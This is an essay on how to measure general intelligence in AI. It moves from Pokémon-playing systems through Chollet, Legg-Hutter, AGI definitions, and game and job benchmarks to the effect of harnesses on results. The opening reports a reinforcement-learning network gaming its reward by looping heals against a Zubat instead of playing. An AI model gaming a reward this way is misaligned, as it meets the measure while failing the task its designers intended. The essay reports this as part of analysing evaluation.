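With no reward for new locations, the network barely moved. With ten times the reward, it did almost nothing but explore, and it avoided battles because they used up steps. When it started with Bulbasaur, it learned that healing earned more reward than playing. Bulbasaur has a move that drains an opponent's health, and wild Zubats have one that drains it back, so a battle between them could go on almost forever while the network collected rewards for healing. These runs averaged 399 heals, compared with 23 for skilled human players,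 and never got beyond Mt. Moon.

The network could not plan far ahead either. Each step of delay reduced a reward's value by 0.3%. Beating the first gym leader took more than 3,000 steps, and a reward that far away kept only about 0.01% of its value (0.997³⁰⁰⁰). When the network could pick its first Pokémon, it consistently took Charmander, a poor choice against that leader, because reaching either of the others required one or two more button presses.

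None of these networks reached the third gym, which lay behind a tree that the player had to cut down. The researchers did not test whether what the networks had learned would transfer to a changed version of the game. A year later, *PokeRL* (Mudireddy and Patibandla, 2026) still described this kind of training as brittle and prone to loops. Its system was meant only to leave the house, find tall grass and win the first battle against the player's rival. So a network can finish Pokémon Red without much foresight if people who understand the game spend a long time adjusting the network's rewards.

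### Skill that developers can buy

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that skill at a fixed task does not by itself show general intelligence, because developers can reach almost any level of skill by giving a system enough priors (built-in knowledge) or experience (training data and practice). Deep Blue had a great many priors. OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2, had the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. It beat the world champions in 2019, but some less accomplished players found ways to beat it within days of OpenAI opening it to the public.

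For Chollet, skill is therefore the product of intelligence rather than intelligence itself. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks. Leaving out some weights, each task contributes

GD ÷ (P + E)

where GD is generalisation difficulty, P is priors and E is experience. The full formula averages this over the possible courses of training and over all the tasks in the range, and gives more weight to valuable tasks and higher levels of skill.

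Chollet defined generalisation difficulty, priors and experience relative to the length of the shortest computer program that performs the task to the required standard. Generalisation difficulty is the share of that program that one could not get from the shortest program that does best on the training examples. It is 0 if the examples contain everything necessary, and close to 1 if they contain almost nothing. Priors are the share that the system already has before training. Experience is the relevant information that the system receives during training and did not already have, divided by the length of the program. It can exceed 1, because a system that forgets something has to receive it again.

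Suppose two systems, A and B, learn a new game from the same examples and end up playing equally well. Each starts with 10% of the information it needs, gets another 40% from the examples, and must work out the remaining 50% for itself. A learns from the examples straight away, while B keeps forgetting them and has to go through them six times. A third system, C, plays just as well after practising on the same situations that appear in the final test.

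| System | GD | P | E | GD ÷ (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| C | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |

A, B and C would all get the same score. But on Chollet's measure, A is five times as efficient as B at learning this game, and C's success is no evidence of intelligence, because its training left it nothing to work out. A finished game or a resolved software issue is just as ambiguous unless observers know what the system started with and how much it practised. Any walkthroughs a language model had memorised would count as experience.

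Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real system, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a job. Chollet's formula is therefore more useful for showing what a fair comparison would have to hold constant than for producing scores. The ARC-AGI puzzles are his attempt at a practical test.

Efficiency may also not be the right thing to measure, since none of the four definitions of AGI that Todd compares is mainly about how efficiently a system learned. An employer whose AI does every job in the office has little reason to care that it read a million times more than any employee. But offices keep producing work that nobody has done before, and developers cannot supply examples of that work in advance. Efficiency therefore matters under those definitions too, but only because a system without it would eventually fail at something new.

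### A machine that looks up its answers

An extreme case of skill supplied in advance by programmers is a machine that the philosopher Ned Block described in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block was arguing against the idea that holding a sensible conversation is enough to make a machine intelligent. In an hour-long typed conversation, a judge and a machine can type only so many characters, so the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite. Block imagined a team of programmers who list every conversation in which the machine's side makes sense. After each remark from the judge, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with everything typed so far and types the next line.

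The machine would converse as well as its programmers could with plenty of time to think, but it only looks things up. Block said it had the intelligence of a toaster; the intelligence in its answers belongs to the programmers. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

Nobody could build this machine. If an hour's conversation runs to 10,000 characters and a keyboard has 100, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, while the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block needed only a logically possible case to show that conversation and intelligence are not the same thing. But the impossibility of building the machine matters a great deal to anyone using a conversation as evidence, because a real machine that talks sensibly for an hour cannot be using a complete list. It must produce good answers in some more compact way, and that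 might well involve understanding.

Pokémon Red offers much less protection, because a lookup machine for it would be tiny. Events in the game seem random, but Pleines and colleagues point out that they depend on the player's input, so repeating the same input produces the same game. A fixed list of button presses could therefore finish it without seeing the screen. Skilled human players needed about 17,000 presses for the portion of the game covered in that paper. At the same rate, the whole game would take about 84,000, and the list would fit in a text file smaller than most photographs. The list would fail if anyone changed the starting conditions, so there is good reason to vary them when testing an AI system.

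### Why no benchmark covers everything

Deborah Raji, Emily Bender and colleagues argued in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) that a bigger and more varied test would not avoid these problems. The title comes from a children's book in which Grover, a puppet from *Sesame Street*, visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the world. He walks through rooms of particular things and then reaches a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside.

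"AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark" takes as its main examples ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of English-language tasks. Researchers had treated progress on these as progress towards general vision and general language understanding. The paper objects that any dataset is finite and comes from a particular place, time and purpose. A dataset's makers choose what to include, and those choices determine what a high score means. In the usual version of ImageNet, for example, about 120 of the 1,000 categories are dog breeds. A model that does well on it is good at sorting those photographs into those categories. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure.

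Pollsters can estimate the opinions of millions from a sample of 1,000 voters because they know who the voters are and can choose among them at random. There is no list of all cognitive tasks from which to draw a random sample, so researchers pick tasks that are convenient, easy to mark or already popular. Pokémon Red, for example, is a game that David Hershey thought would be fun. A claim to measure general ability therefore needs support from outside the test. Benchmarks can still be useful, and Raji and colleagues recommend them for specific, clearly described purposes.

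### Progress that a player rarely loses

A commenter on LessWrong made a different objection, based on Pokémon's structure rather than its familiarity. Players almost never lose progress, since they cannot lose a badge or undo a victory over a gym leader, and they face obstacles one at a time. A player with a reasonable chance of getting past each obstacle will therefore finish eventually, even if most attempts fail. On this view, the game supplies the long-term plan, so it tests whether a system can solve a series of fairly different problems, not whether it can work out for itself which problems to solve to reach a large goal.

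Equally skilled players can need very different numbers of attempts to finish a task, depending on how much progress they lose with each failure. Suppose a task has 20 obstacles, and a player has a 50% chance of passing each one at every attempt. Finishing takes an average of 40 attempts if the player keeps all progress, 420 if each failure sends the player back one obstacle, and 2,097,150 if each failure sends the player back to the beginning.

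The game's storyline largely fits this description. In *Team Rocket*, the developers of the small network note that the player must complete the quests against the criminal gang in a fixed order and can solve the puzzles by brute force. They concluded that a player had to either read the text or explore the whole world, and they chose exploration because it was enough.

Pleines and colleagues' networks did badly at one short episode in which the player can lose progress. A character called Bill needs the player to do three things in the right order without leaving his house, and a player who leaves early has to start again. In one set of runs, 71% visited the house but only 19% completed the task. The version with memory completed it in 48% of runs, even though only 49% reached the nearby city. The results varied widely between training runs, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but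 they suggest that memory becomes much more useful once a player can lose progress.

*The Environment* lists several ways a player can get permanently stuck, such as getting rid of an essential Pokémon or running out of money before a stage that charges for entry. Avoiding these takes some foresight. However, the developers guarded against some of them with scripts, including the one that provided unlimited money, so their network needed less foresight than a person would.

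The game also saves only official progress, such as badges. A player can still lose its knowledge of where to go, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet once did when it deleted its own notes on the route through Mt. Moon. The objection is therefore a good reason to be unimpressed by a finish that took an enormous number of steps, but a weaker reason to dismiss a quick one. It also makes failure look worse, since a system that can't finish a game that saves its progress would presumably struggle with a project that doesn't save it.

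### Does the argument prove too much?

Schools and employers routinely judge people on a few tasks, often sensibly. If one task cannot show general intelligence in a machine, it may seem that it cannot show it in a person either. If the argument made judging people this way unreasonable, that would count against the argument.

The usual reply is that people's brains follow much the same plan, while machines share no such common design. Nearly everyone learns to talk, find their way around and deal with other people, so observers already believe that a stranger has general intelligence, and seeing the stranger play a good game of chess hardly changes that belief. Chess skill is also weak evidence of how clever the stranger is compared with other people. A 2016 review by Burgoyne and colleagues found only a modest relationship between chess skill and reasoning ability. Observers can safely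 assume that a chess player can also make a sandwich because the player is human, an assumption nobody could make about Deep Blue.

Human limits also rule out many of the ways machines succeed. Someone who finishes Pokémon Red for the first time has usually had only about a day's worth of practice. People can't easily memorise 84,000 button presses, and nobody adjusts a human player's rewards after each failed attempt. People are just as cautious about judging each other's ability when such limits don't apply. For example, a teacher who discovers that a student had the exam answers beforehand ignores the mark.

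This reply does not rule out that a single task could eventually be informative. The shared human architecture matters because it lets people infer which abilities usually come together, and researchers could discover similar patterns among machines. If language models of a certain kind nearly always had a wide range of abilities once they could pass a particular test, a pass by another model of that kind would be evidence that it had them too. That inference would still depend on what researchers had learned from other tests.

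Sceptics are also accused of moving the goalposts, by calling a task a mark of intelligence until a machine does it and then deciding that it never was. This would be fair if they dismissed every success without looking at how the machine achieved it. With Deep Blue, they could point to its search and its table of values, neither of which was any use outside chess. The small Pokémon network is similarly specialised, because it takes in facts about one game and learned from rewards that make sense only in that game.

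Claude is harder to judge, because the network's success does not show that Claude also finished the game in a narrow way. Claude played without rewards designed for the game, and the same model can write software and discuss poetry. These are good reasons to think it is more general than the network, but they come from what it does outside the game.

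## The case for testing many tasks at once

The obvious remedy for the problem Deep Blue exposed is to test a machine on many different tasks. Developers can build a narrow system for almost any single task, but that system should fail at most others. Supporters of this approach hold that only performance across a sample of tasks can show generality, but they disagree about what to sample from. Some propose every environment a computer can simulate, and others propose the abilities psychologists measure in people, the games people invent, or paid work.

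Several tests could be much better than one. In the earlier example, 95% of general systems and 50% of non-general ones pass the test. If a system has a 10% chance of being general, passing raises that chance to 17%. Now suppose there are ten such tests, and that among systems of either kind, passing one makes passing another no more likely. A general system would then have about a 60% chance of passing all ten, and a non-general one about a 0.1% chance. Passing all ten would therefore raise the system's chance of being general from 10% to about 99%.

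Real tests are never this independent. Developers can train one system for all ten, and if the same shortcut works on every test, ten passes are little better evidence than one. The example also implies that 40% of general systems would fail at least one test, so someone has to decide how much a failure counts. Researchers disagree about that as much as they do about which tests to use.

### Every environment a computer can simulate

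The broadest proposal comes from Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and express this as a formula. After each action, the agent receives an observation and a reward from the environment. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change the guess.

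The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ whose behaviour a computer program can describe, including environments with an element of chance. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so that no single environment can swamp the rest by paying out without limit. K(μ), the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of about one-thousandth and one with a 20-bit description about one-millionth.

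There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They point out that intelligence tests already reward its use. Someone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and continues with 58. If simple environments have the most weight, an agent that assumes simple patterns will do well on average.

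Deep Blue scores very low on this measure, because chess is only one environment and a fairly complicated one. Legg and Hutter rank it below an agent that just keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations, since that agent can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment. Pokémon Red would count for even less than chess. The game fills a one-megabyte cartridge, or about eight million bits. Even compressed a hundredfold, it would have a weight of roughly 2⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰, so finishing it would add practically nothing to an agent's score.

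Like Chollet's formula, this one depends on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate the score exactly. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, and some of those may keep running with no way to tell whether they will eventually produce the right output. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) calls the measure "only asymptotically computable", which means that a calculation can get closer and closer to the true value but can never establish how close it is. A practical test would have to generate a finite number of random programs, try the agent in the environments they describe, and average the results.

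Legg and Hutter reply that they are offering a definition and that tests can come later. They compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity of any kind, although nobody can check for every kind. If they had defined randomness as passing a particular list of tests, someone could construct a sequence with an obvious pattern that passed them all. The same problem arises with AGI, since a developer who knows which tests define it can build a system just to pass them.

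The choice of weights is harder to defend. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. An agent could therefore score very well on puzzles that fit into a line or two of code and still fail in any environment resembling an office. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for giving simpler environments more weight.

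The most damaging criticism, which Hutter himself co-wrote, is that the scores depend on the choice of reference machine, which is in effect the programming language. Changing the language changes K, the length of the shortest program, by at most a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters for many purposes. But in the formula for universal intelligence, a difference of 100 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that with a suitably chosen machine, any behaviour a computer can produce scores close to the maximum. AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on the original machine, can score close to the minimum.

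Leike and Hutter show how the choice of programming language, or reference machine, can favour a particular agent. To favour an agent that only presses the A button, someone can design a language with a very short program for an environment that gives normal rewards while the agent presses A, and gives none for ever after it presses anything else. Because the program is so short, that environment gets most of the weight, and an agent that tries other buttons scores badly. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is entirely subjective unless somebody can identify a natural reference machine.

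Legg and Hutter had recognised the problem in 2007 and suggested using only very simple machines. They expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents. Another suggestion is to require that some standard machine can simulate the chosen one with a short program. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that this only moves the arbitrary choice to the standard machine. The proof shows that mathematics alone cannot settle which environments matter. It doesn't show that scores in ordinary languages would be misleading, because no one would pick a rigged language by accident.

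Universal intelligence is also hard to use as a test for AGI in the usual sense. The measure is meant to be free of human bias, but every definition of AGI that Todd compares is about human tasks or human levels of skill. Legg and Hutter think that people may not score particularly highly compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses. If so, a machine could outscore people without being able to do most of what they do, and a machine that could do everything people do might get an unremarkable score.

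### Ten abilities from human psychology

The opposite approach starts from people. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". Bengio is a co-author, and the ten capabilities in his definition, mentioned earlier, come from this paper.

The list is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Over more than a century, researchers have given people many mental tests and used factor analysis, a statistical method, to find groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory arranges the results in layers, with dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory above them, and a general factor at the top. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one standard version has 16 broad abilities,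 and Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones and derived their ten domains from the rest. Each domain is worth 10% of the total.

| Domain (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
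| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Many of the tasks are easy for people. One is a question about which strategy won Napoleon his South African campaign, and the right answer is that he never fought there. The tasks for memory storage include remembering the gist of a story and sticking to a user's corrections over time. GPT-5 scored zero on storage because it could not keep learning from experience.

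A single demanding task can hide a gap like this. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for cases where an AI system uses a strength to make up for a weakness, such as putting an entire program into the model's context because it cannot remember the program from one day to the next. Claude's notes in Pokémon are a similar workaround. Even if the notes were good enough for Claude to finish the game, a direct test of memory would show that the ability was missing.

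However, it is unclear how much outside help a test of memory should allow. People use notebooks too, and a commenter on Todd's essay argues that comparisons with human ability are somewhat arbitrary, because a mathematician with a pencil can do far more than one without. Todd expects GPT-5.4 to do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, if it runs in a harness that lets it act as an agent. Counting that improvement would mean giving credit for what Hendrycks and colleagues regard as a contortion.

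Later scores are hard to find. In August 2026, the project's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the published totals are of little use for judging the models of late 2026. Scores may be scarce partly because the definition is a list of tasks, not a dataset that a computer can mark, so people have to assess each ability by hand with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for developers to train for the test, but different graders can give the same model different scores.

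### What to do with a zero

The total is an arithmetic mean, so a strength in one domain can offset a weakness in another. A system that scores 100% in nine domains and 0% in the tenth gets 90%. Its geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, would be 0%.

| Scores in the ten domains | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Nine at 100%, one at 0% | 90% | 0% |
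| Nine at 100%, one at 30% | 93% | 89% |
| All ten at 50% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-5 as published | 57% | 0% |
| GPT-5 with 30% for memory storage | 60% | 54% |

Raising GPT-5's memory storage score from 0% to 30% would add only 3 points to its arithmetic mean but 54 to its geometric mean. The geometric mean is more accurate if a small amount of memory would transform what the system could do, and the arithmetic mean is more accurate if it would be one modest improvement among many.

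Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential domain, because abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, for example, and learning needs storage that lasts. Fourati uses a family of averages

AGI(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) ÷ 10]^(1/p)

where s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores in the ten domains and p sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, and at −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which is harsher still. Fourati's coherence score is the average of AGI(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. On this measure, GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7% and GPT-5 from 58% to 24%. (Fourati's starting figure for GPT-5 is a point higher than the one Hendrycks and colleagues now give.) A system with nine perfect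 scores and one zero would get a little under 40%.

The exact values depend on how zeros are handled. GPT-5's zero for storage should make its geometric mean 0%, but Fourati reports 16% after replacing each zero with a tiny positive number. With the domain scores in the first table, a replacement of one-millionth of full marks gives about 15%, while a replacement of 1% gives 39%. The choice more than doubles the result, even though nobody can measure memory precisely enough to tell those two replacement scores apart.

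Fourati supports the measure by noting that GPT-5's 24% is closer than 58% to its scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. Two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18% on it. This is weak evidence, because a percentage of puzzles solved and an average over ten abilities are on different scales, and there is no particular reason for them to agree.

Hendrycks and colleagues largely accept the objection to their total score. They say that a system with 90% overall and zero on memory storage would have a form of amnesia that severely limited it, and they recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total. This is sensible, but it leaves open which profiles, other than a perfect one, count as AGI.

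A geometric mean has its own problem, because a zero in any domain makes the total zero. The blind person in the earlier example would score zero for visual processing and therefore 0% overall. An arithmetic mean would give that person up to 90%, which seems much closer to the truth. A person who could form no new memories would get the same two totals, although most people would consider that a far more serious limitation. No formula that treats the ten domains alike can reflect this difference. Someone has to judge which abilities general intelligence requires before choosing a rule for combining the scores.

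### Whether the human list suits a machine

Psychologists arrived at the Cattell-Horn-Carroll abilities by studying how people differ. Factor analysis relies on those differences, so it cannot detect an ability that everyone in the sample has to the same degree. For example, practically all adults realise when they have already left a cave, so a test for people doesn't need to measure this. But a machine may lack abilities that people share, and a battery designed to distinguish one person from another could easily fail to test for them. Todd suspects that even a score of 100% would not be enough for AGI, because some of the missing abilities will be hard to turn into a benchmark.

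The list may also include abilities a machine does not need. A system can lose marks because it cannot keep a musical beat or draw circles quickly with a mouse. These are worth only about 1% each, but they make a perfect score a poor requirement for general intelligence. According to the paper, 100% represents someone who has mastered every tested area, a higher standard than having a college degree, so many people who are clearly generally intelligent would fall short.

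Other researchers have derived a different measure from the same psychological theory, which does not settle how much physical ability should count. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives half the weight to sensorimotor ability, on the grounds that having a body is central to human cognition. A language model without a body could score at most 50%, however well it reasoned. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude physical skills because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and limbs.

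*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes this point more generally. Supporters of a definition cannot rewrite the theory of human abilities, so the theory provides some protection against moving goalposts. But they can still choose how to adapt the tests to machines, how to weight each domain, whether memory aids count, and how to combine the results. The definition also leaves open whether a system must pursue goals by itself or only answer well when prompted. This matters a lot for Pokémon, where most of Claude's trouble involved pursuing a goal.

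The best argument for testing AI systems against a list of human abilities is that people are the only agreed example of general intelligence, and AGI is nearly always defined by comparison with them. This justifies using the list to check what a system might lack. But a machine with every ability on the list might not behave like a person with those abilities, because the list leaves out whatever psychologists had no reason to measure.

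### Every game people might invent

Games offer a way to test machines on human tasks without first deciding which abilities those tasks involve. *AI GAMESTORE* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing machines on a sample from the "Multiverse of Human Games", which contains all the games that people could devise for one another and enjoy. Games that people are more likely to invent and pass on would count for more. The proposal resembles universal intelligence, but the weights come from human culture instead of program length, because nobody would want to play most games in the space of all possible programs.

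The argument for games is that people invent them partly as practice for life. They involve planning, exploration, physical skill and guessing what others are thinking, and good games are designed so that new players can learn them. A machine would need a very wide range of abilities to learn any such game as quickly as a typical person. Success across all these games is therefore a much better candidate for a sufficient indicator of general intelligence than success at Pokémon alone.

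For a first version, the researchers took the 100 most popular games in five categories from Apple's App Store in each of 15 countries, and added 500 independent games from the online shop Steam. They kept those with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. A language model then selected games that a player could try in a few minutes, produced a score and needed little specialist knowledge, which left 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a new version of each from a description, and a person played it and asked for corrections until it worked. Making each game took about 30 minutes on average. The researchers keep 90 of the games private so that developers cannot train on them.

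The 106 human players each tried ten games, for two minutes per game. Seven models played every game three times. Because models respond too slowly to play in real time, the harness paused the game every second, showed the model recent screenshots and its own notes, and had it choose what to press in each fifth of the next second. The model could make 120 such decisions, which covered two minutes of game time.

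GPT-5.2 did best, averaging about 8% of the median human score. The top six models were too close together for their ranking to mean much. Models got less than 1% of the human score on roughly a third of the games and 10–30% on most of the others, though they beat the median person at a few easy ones. They did worst at games that required memory, planning or working out hidden rules. In a puzzle about sorting coloured liquids, GPT-5.2 kept trying to pour one colour onto another after the game had blocked the move. People made the same mistake at first but soon learned not to.

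The 8% figure is a geometric mean in which any score below 1% of the human median counts as 1%. A model that equalled the median person on half the games and scored zero on the other half would have a geometric mean of only 10%, but an arithmetic mean of about 50%. The 8% therefore partly reflects how often the models fail completely, and does not mean that they are a tenth as good as people at a typical game.

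One objection is that the harness caused the failures, since a person can react at any moment while the model has to commit to a full second of button presses in advance. Ying and colleagues answer that the models did about as badly at puzzles and turn-based games, where coordination and quick reactions hardly matter. This is a good answer about speed, but a harness affects more than speed. On the ten public games, Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code scored 12.5%, compared with 5.9% for Opus 4.5 in the standard harness. Both the model and the harness had changed, so we can't tell which was responsible for the higher score. The uncertainty range for Opus 4.5, about 2% to 17%, also includes the later result. The study has no scores for any newer model.

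The more serious limitation is that the 100 games are a narrow sample of what they are supposed to represent. They are casual games that people play on a keyboard for two minutes. Coordination is the main demand in 39 of them, and memory in none. A system could do well at all of them and still lack the ability that made Pokémon an interesting test, which is keeping track of a goal for three days. The researchers acknowledge this and plan to add longer games with richer storylines. They can also add games more easily than the makers of a fixed benchmark can, because people keep inventing new ones.

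Giving people and machines the same amount of experience is also difficult. An adult trying one of these games for the first time has probably played many like it and has spent decades watching objects fall and roll. A model has read about many games but may have played few. The researchers give both the same time limit but leave open how to match their other experience.

### Paid work

Nils Nilsson, an early AI researcher at Stanford, suggested in 2005 that an employment test should replace the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in a typed conversation. The new test would measure progress towards human-level AI by the share of human jobs that machines could do acceptably. Employers had chosen the tasks in these jobs because they wanted them done, so researchers could not pick whichever ones were convenient.

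However, if a different machine can do each job, thousands of specialised programs could together pass the test without any of them being general. Nilsson anticipated this and argued for building general-purpose systems that could learn any of the thousands of jobs people do. Under that version of the test, the same system has to both do the accounts and write the legal brief.

Two benchmarks from 2025 apply the idea in a limited form. For GDPval, OpenAI asked experienced professionals in 44 occupations to write tasks based on their own work. Other professionals compared a model's result with a human expert's without knowing which was which. At the benchmark's release that September, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, equalled or beat the human in just under half of the comparisons. By December, OpenAI reported about 71% for its own GPT-5.2. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety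 and Scale AI published in October, uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video and game design. A client would probably have accepted the best AI agent's work on only 2.5% of them.

These figures are about a year old, but they still show how heavily a score for "real work" depends on which work the benchmark samples. The first results from the two benchmarks came out within weeks of each other, yet GDPval suggests near parity with professionals and the freelance benchmark suggests almost total failure. GDPval's tasks mostly end in a document or a spreadsheet and take an expert about a day. The freelance projects are usually longer and involve many kinds of file, and a flaw in one part can make the whole project useless to a client.

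Hendrycks and colleagues object to economic definitions of AGI, such as one that OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered: an AI that can make $100 billion in profit. The iPhone has earned its maker billions without being generally intelligent, so earnings alone cannot show generality. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "Replacement AI" for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people, and they treat it as a separate milestone from AGI.

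This objection is strong against profit as a measure, but weaker against tests that grade the work itself across many occupations. Even those tests leave out some of what makes a person employable. The tasks come with instructions and the necessary files, so somebody has already decided what needs doing. An employee usually has to work that out, and has to remember what a client disliked from one month to the next.

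## Does finishing Pokémon measure the model?

The value of a test made of many tasks depends on what each task measures, which can be hard to determine for Pokémon. When a language model finishes the game, some of the credit may belong to the harness, which can read the screen or find a path for the model, and some to walkthroughs the model learned from the internet. Several models have now finished a Pokémon game with different amounts of help, which provides some evidence about each contribution.

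### The main runs

Red and Blue are nearly identical versions of the original game, Crystal belongs to the next generation, and FireRed is a remake of Red with the same towns and much the same story. In the table, a step is one decision by the model, which may lead to one or more button presses.

| Model | Game | Help from the harness | Steps | Hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Red | Moderate | 35,000 | About 140 | Three badges |
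| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Blue | Heavy | 106,505 | 813 | Finished, May 2025 |
| GPT-5 | Red | Heavy | 6,470 | — | Finished, August 2025 |
| GPT-5.1 | Crystal | Fairly light, with a minimap | 9,454 | 108 | Finished, late 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Red | Fairly light | 230,000 | About 1,400 (estimate) | Eight badges, stuck in Victory Road |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Red | Fairly light | 30,000 to reach Victory Road | — | Stuck there for months |
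| Claude Opus 4.7 | Red | Fairly light, with new tools | Not comparable | — | Finished, May 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 | FireRed | Screenshots only | Not published | Not published | Finished, announced June 2026 |

The table does not rank the models, because steps and hours mean different things in different runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro took 16 times as many steps as GPT-5, but one harness may allow a single button press per step and another a walk across town. Hours depend partly on how fast a company's servers respond. Figures for the same model can also differ. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) gives 406 hours for Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of 813, probably because it describes a later run. The estimate for Opus 4.5 assumes that it kept up the pace of its first 48,854 steps, which took a little over 300 hours.

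A fair comparison would put every model in the same harness. By late 2025 nobody had done this for a whole game, partly because of the cost. Independent developers had built the GPT and Gemini streams. Mint reports that the companies later gave them some support, but each developer could use only one company's models for free.

### What the harnesses supplied

Anthropic has published a basic version of Claude's harness. According to Hu's *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, the harness takes facts from the game's memory, including the player's coordinates, money, badges and Pokémon, and the text of any dialogue, so Claude can follow the story without being able to read the screen.

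The version on the 2025 stream gave Claude more help. Its overlay marked the tiles the player could walk on, and labels marked people and items. Claude also had a navigation tool. A second copy of Claude, known as the critic, regularly reviewed the first one's actions and tried to stop it from getting stuck.

Gemini's original harness took over even more of the navigation. It gave the model a minimap, data on which tiles it could cross, and two helper agents with instructions that the developer had written in advance. One agent planned routes, and the other solved boulder puzzles of the kind that later stopped Opus 4.5.

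In April 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had got much further in Pokémon than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and people began asking whether it was the better player. The two runs could not answer that. Claude's worst problem was navigation, the task that Gemini's harness simplified most. Gemini also saw pixel art better, and it remembered from its training that the player leaves Cerulean City by cutting down a tree on the east side, which Claude did not know at the time. All three differences helped Gemini, so nobody could tell how much of its lead came from better planning or reasoning, if any did.

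After people criticised the harness, Gemini's developer gradually removed parts of it, and Gemini models kept finishing the game. By about March 2026, one had finished Blue without the minimap, the tile data or the two helpers, which left it with about as much support as Claude had. It could still write Python programs to find paths. That seems fairer than giving it a ready-made pathfinder, since the model had to identify the need for one and then write it.

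The developer of Claude's harness removed the critic, some visual hints and some general advice. For Opus 4.7 he added a tool for zooming in on the screen and another for saving screenshots, and he let the model queue more button presses in one step. Longer queues reduce the step count even if the model plays no better, so step counts for Opus 4.7 are hard to compare with those of earlier models. One viewer suspected that Opus 4.7 pressed more buttons than Opus 4.6 to get equally far. Nobody seems to have tried the older models in the new harness.

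Descriptions of a harness can also mislead. Hu examined nine open-source harnesses for playing Pokémon and found that several gave the model coordinates from the game's memory, even though their makers claimed it saw only the screen. In one, the model never received the screenshot. Only one harness gave the model nothing but screenshots, and it stopped after 100 turns because it had no way to store memories.

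### Several models in one harness

Karten and colleagues made the most careful attempt to separate harness from model. They ran a 2025 competition in which AI systems played Pokémon Emerald from the start until they beat the first gym leader, Roxanne. The systems received the screen image and a few facts about their own Pokémon, such as levels and health, but nothing about puzzles, items or moves. The game kept running while a system computed its reply, so slow replies used up time.

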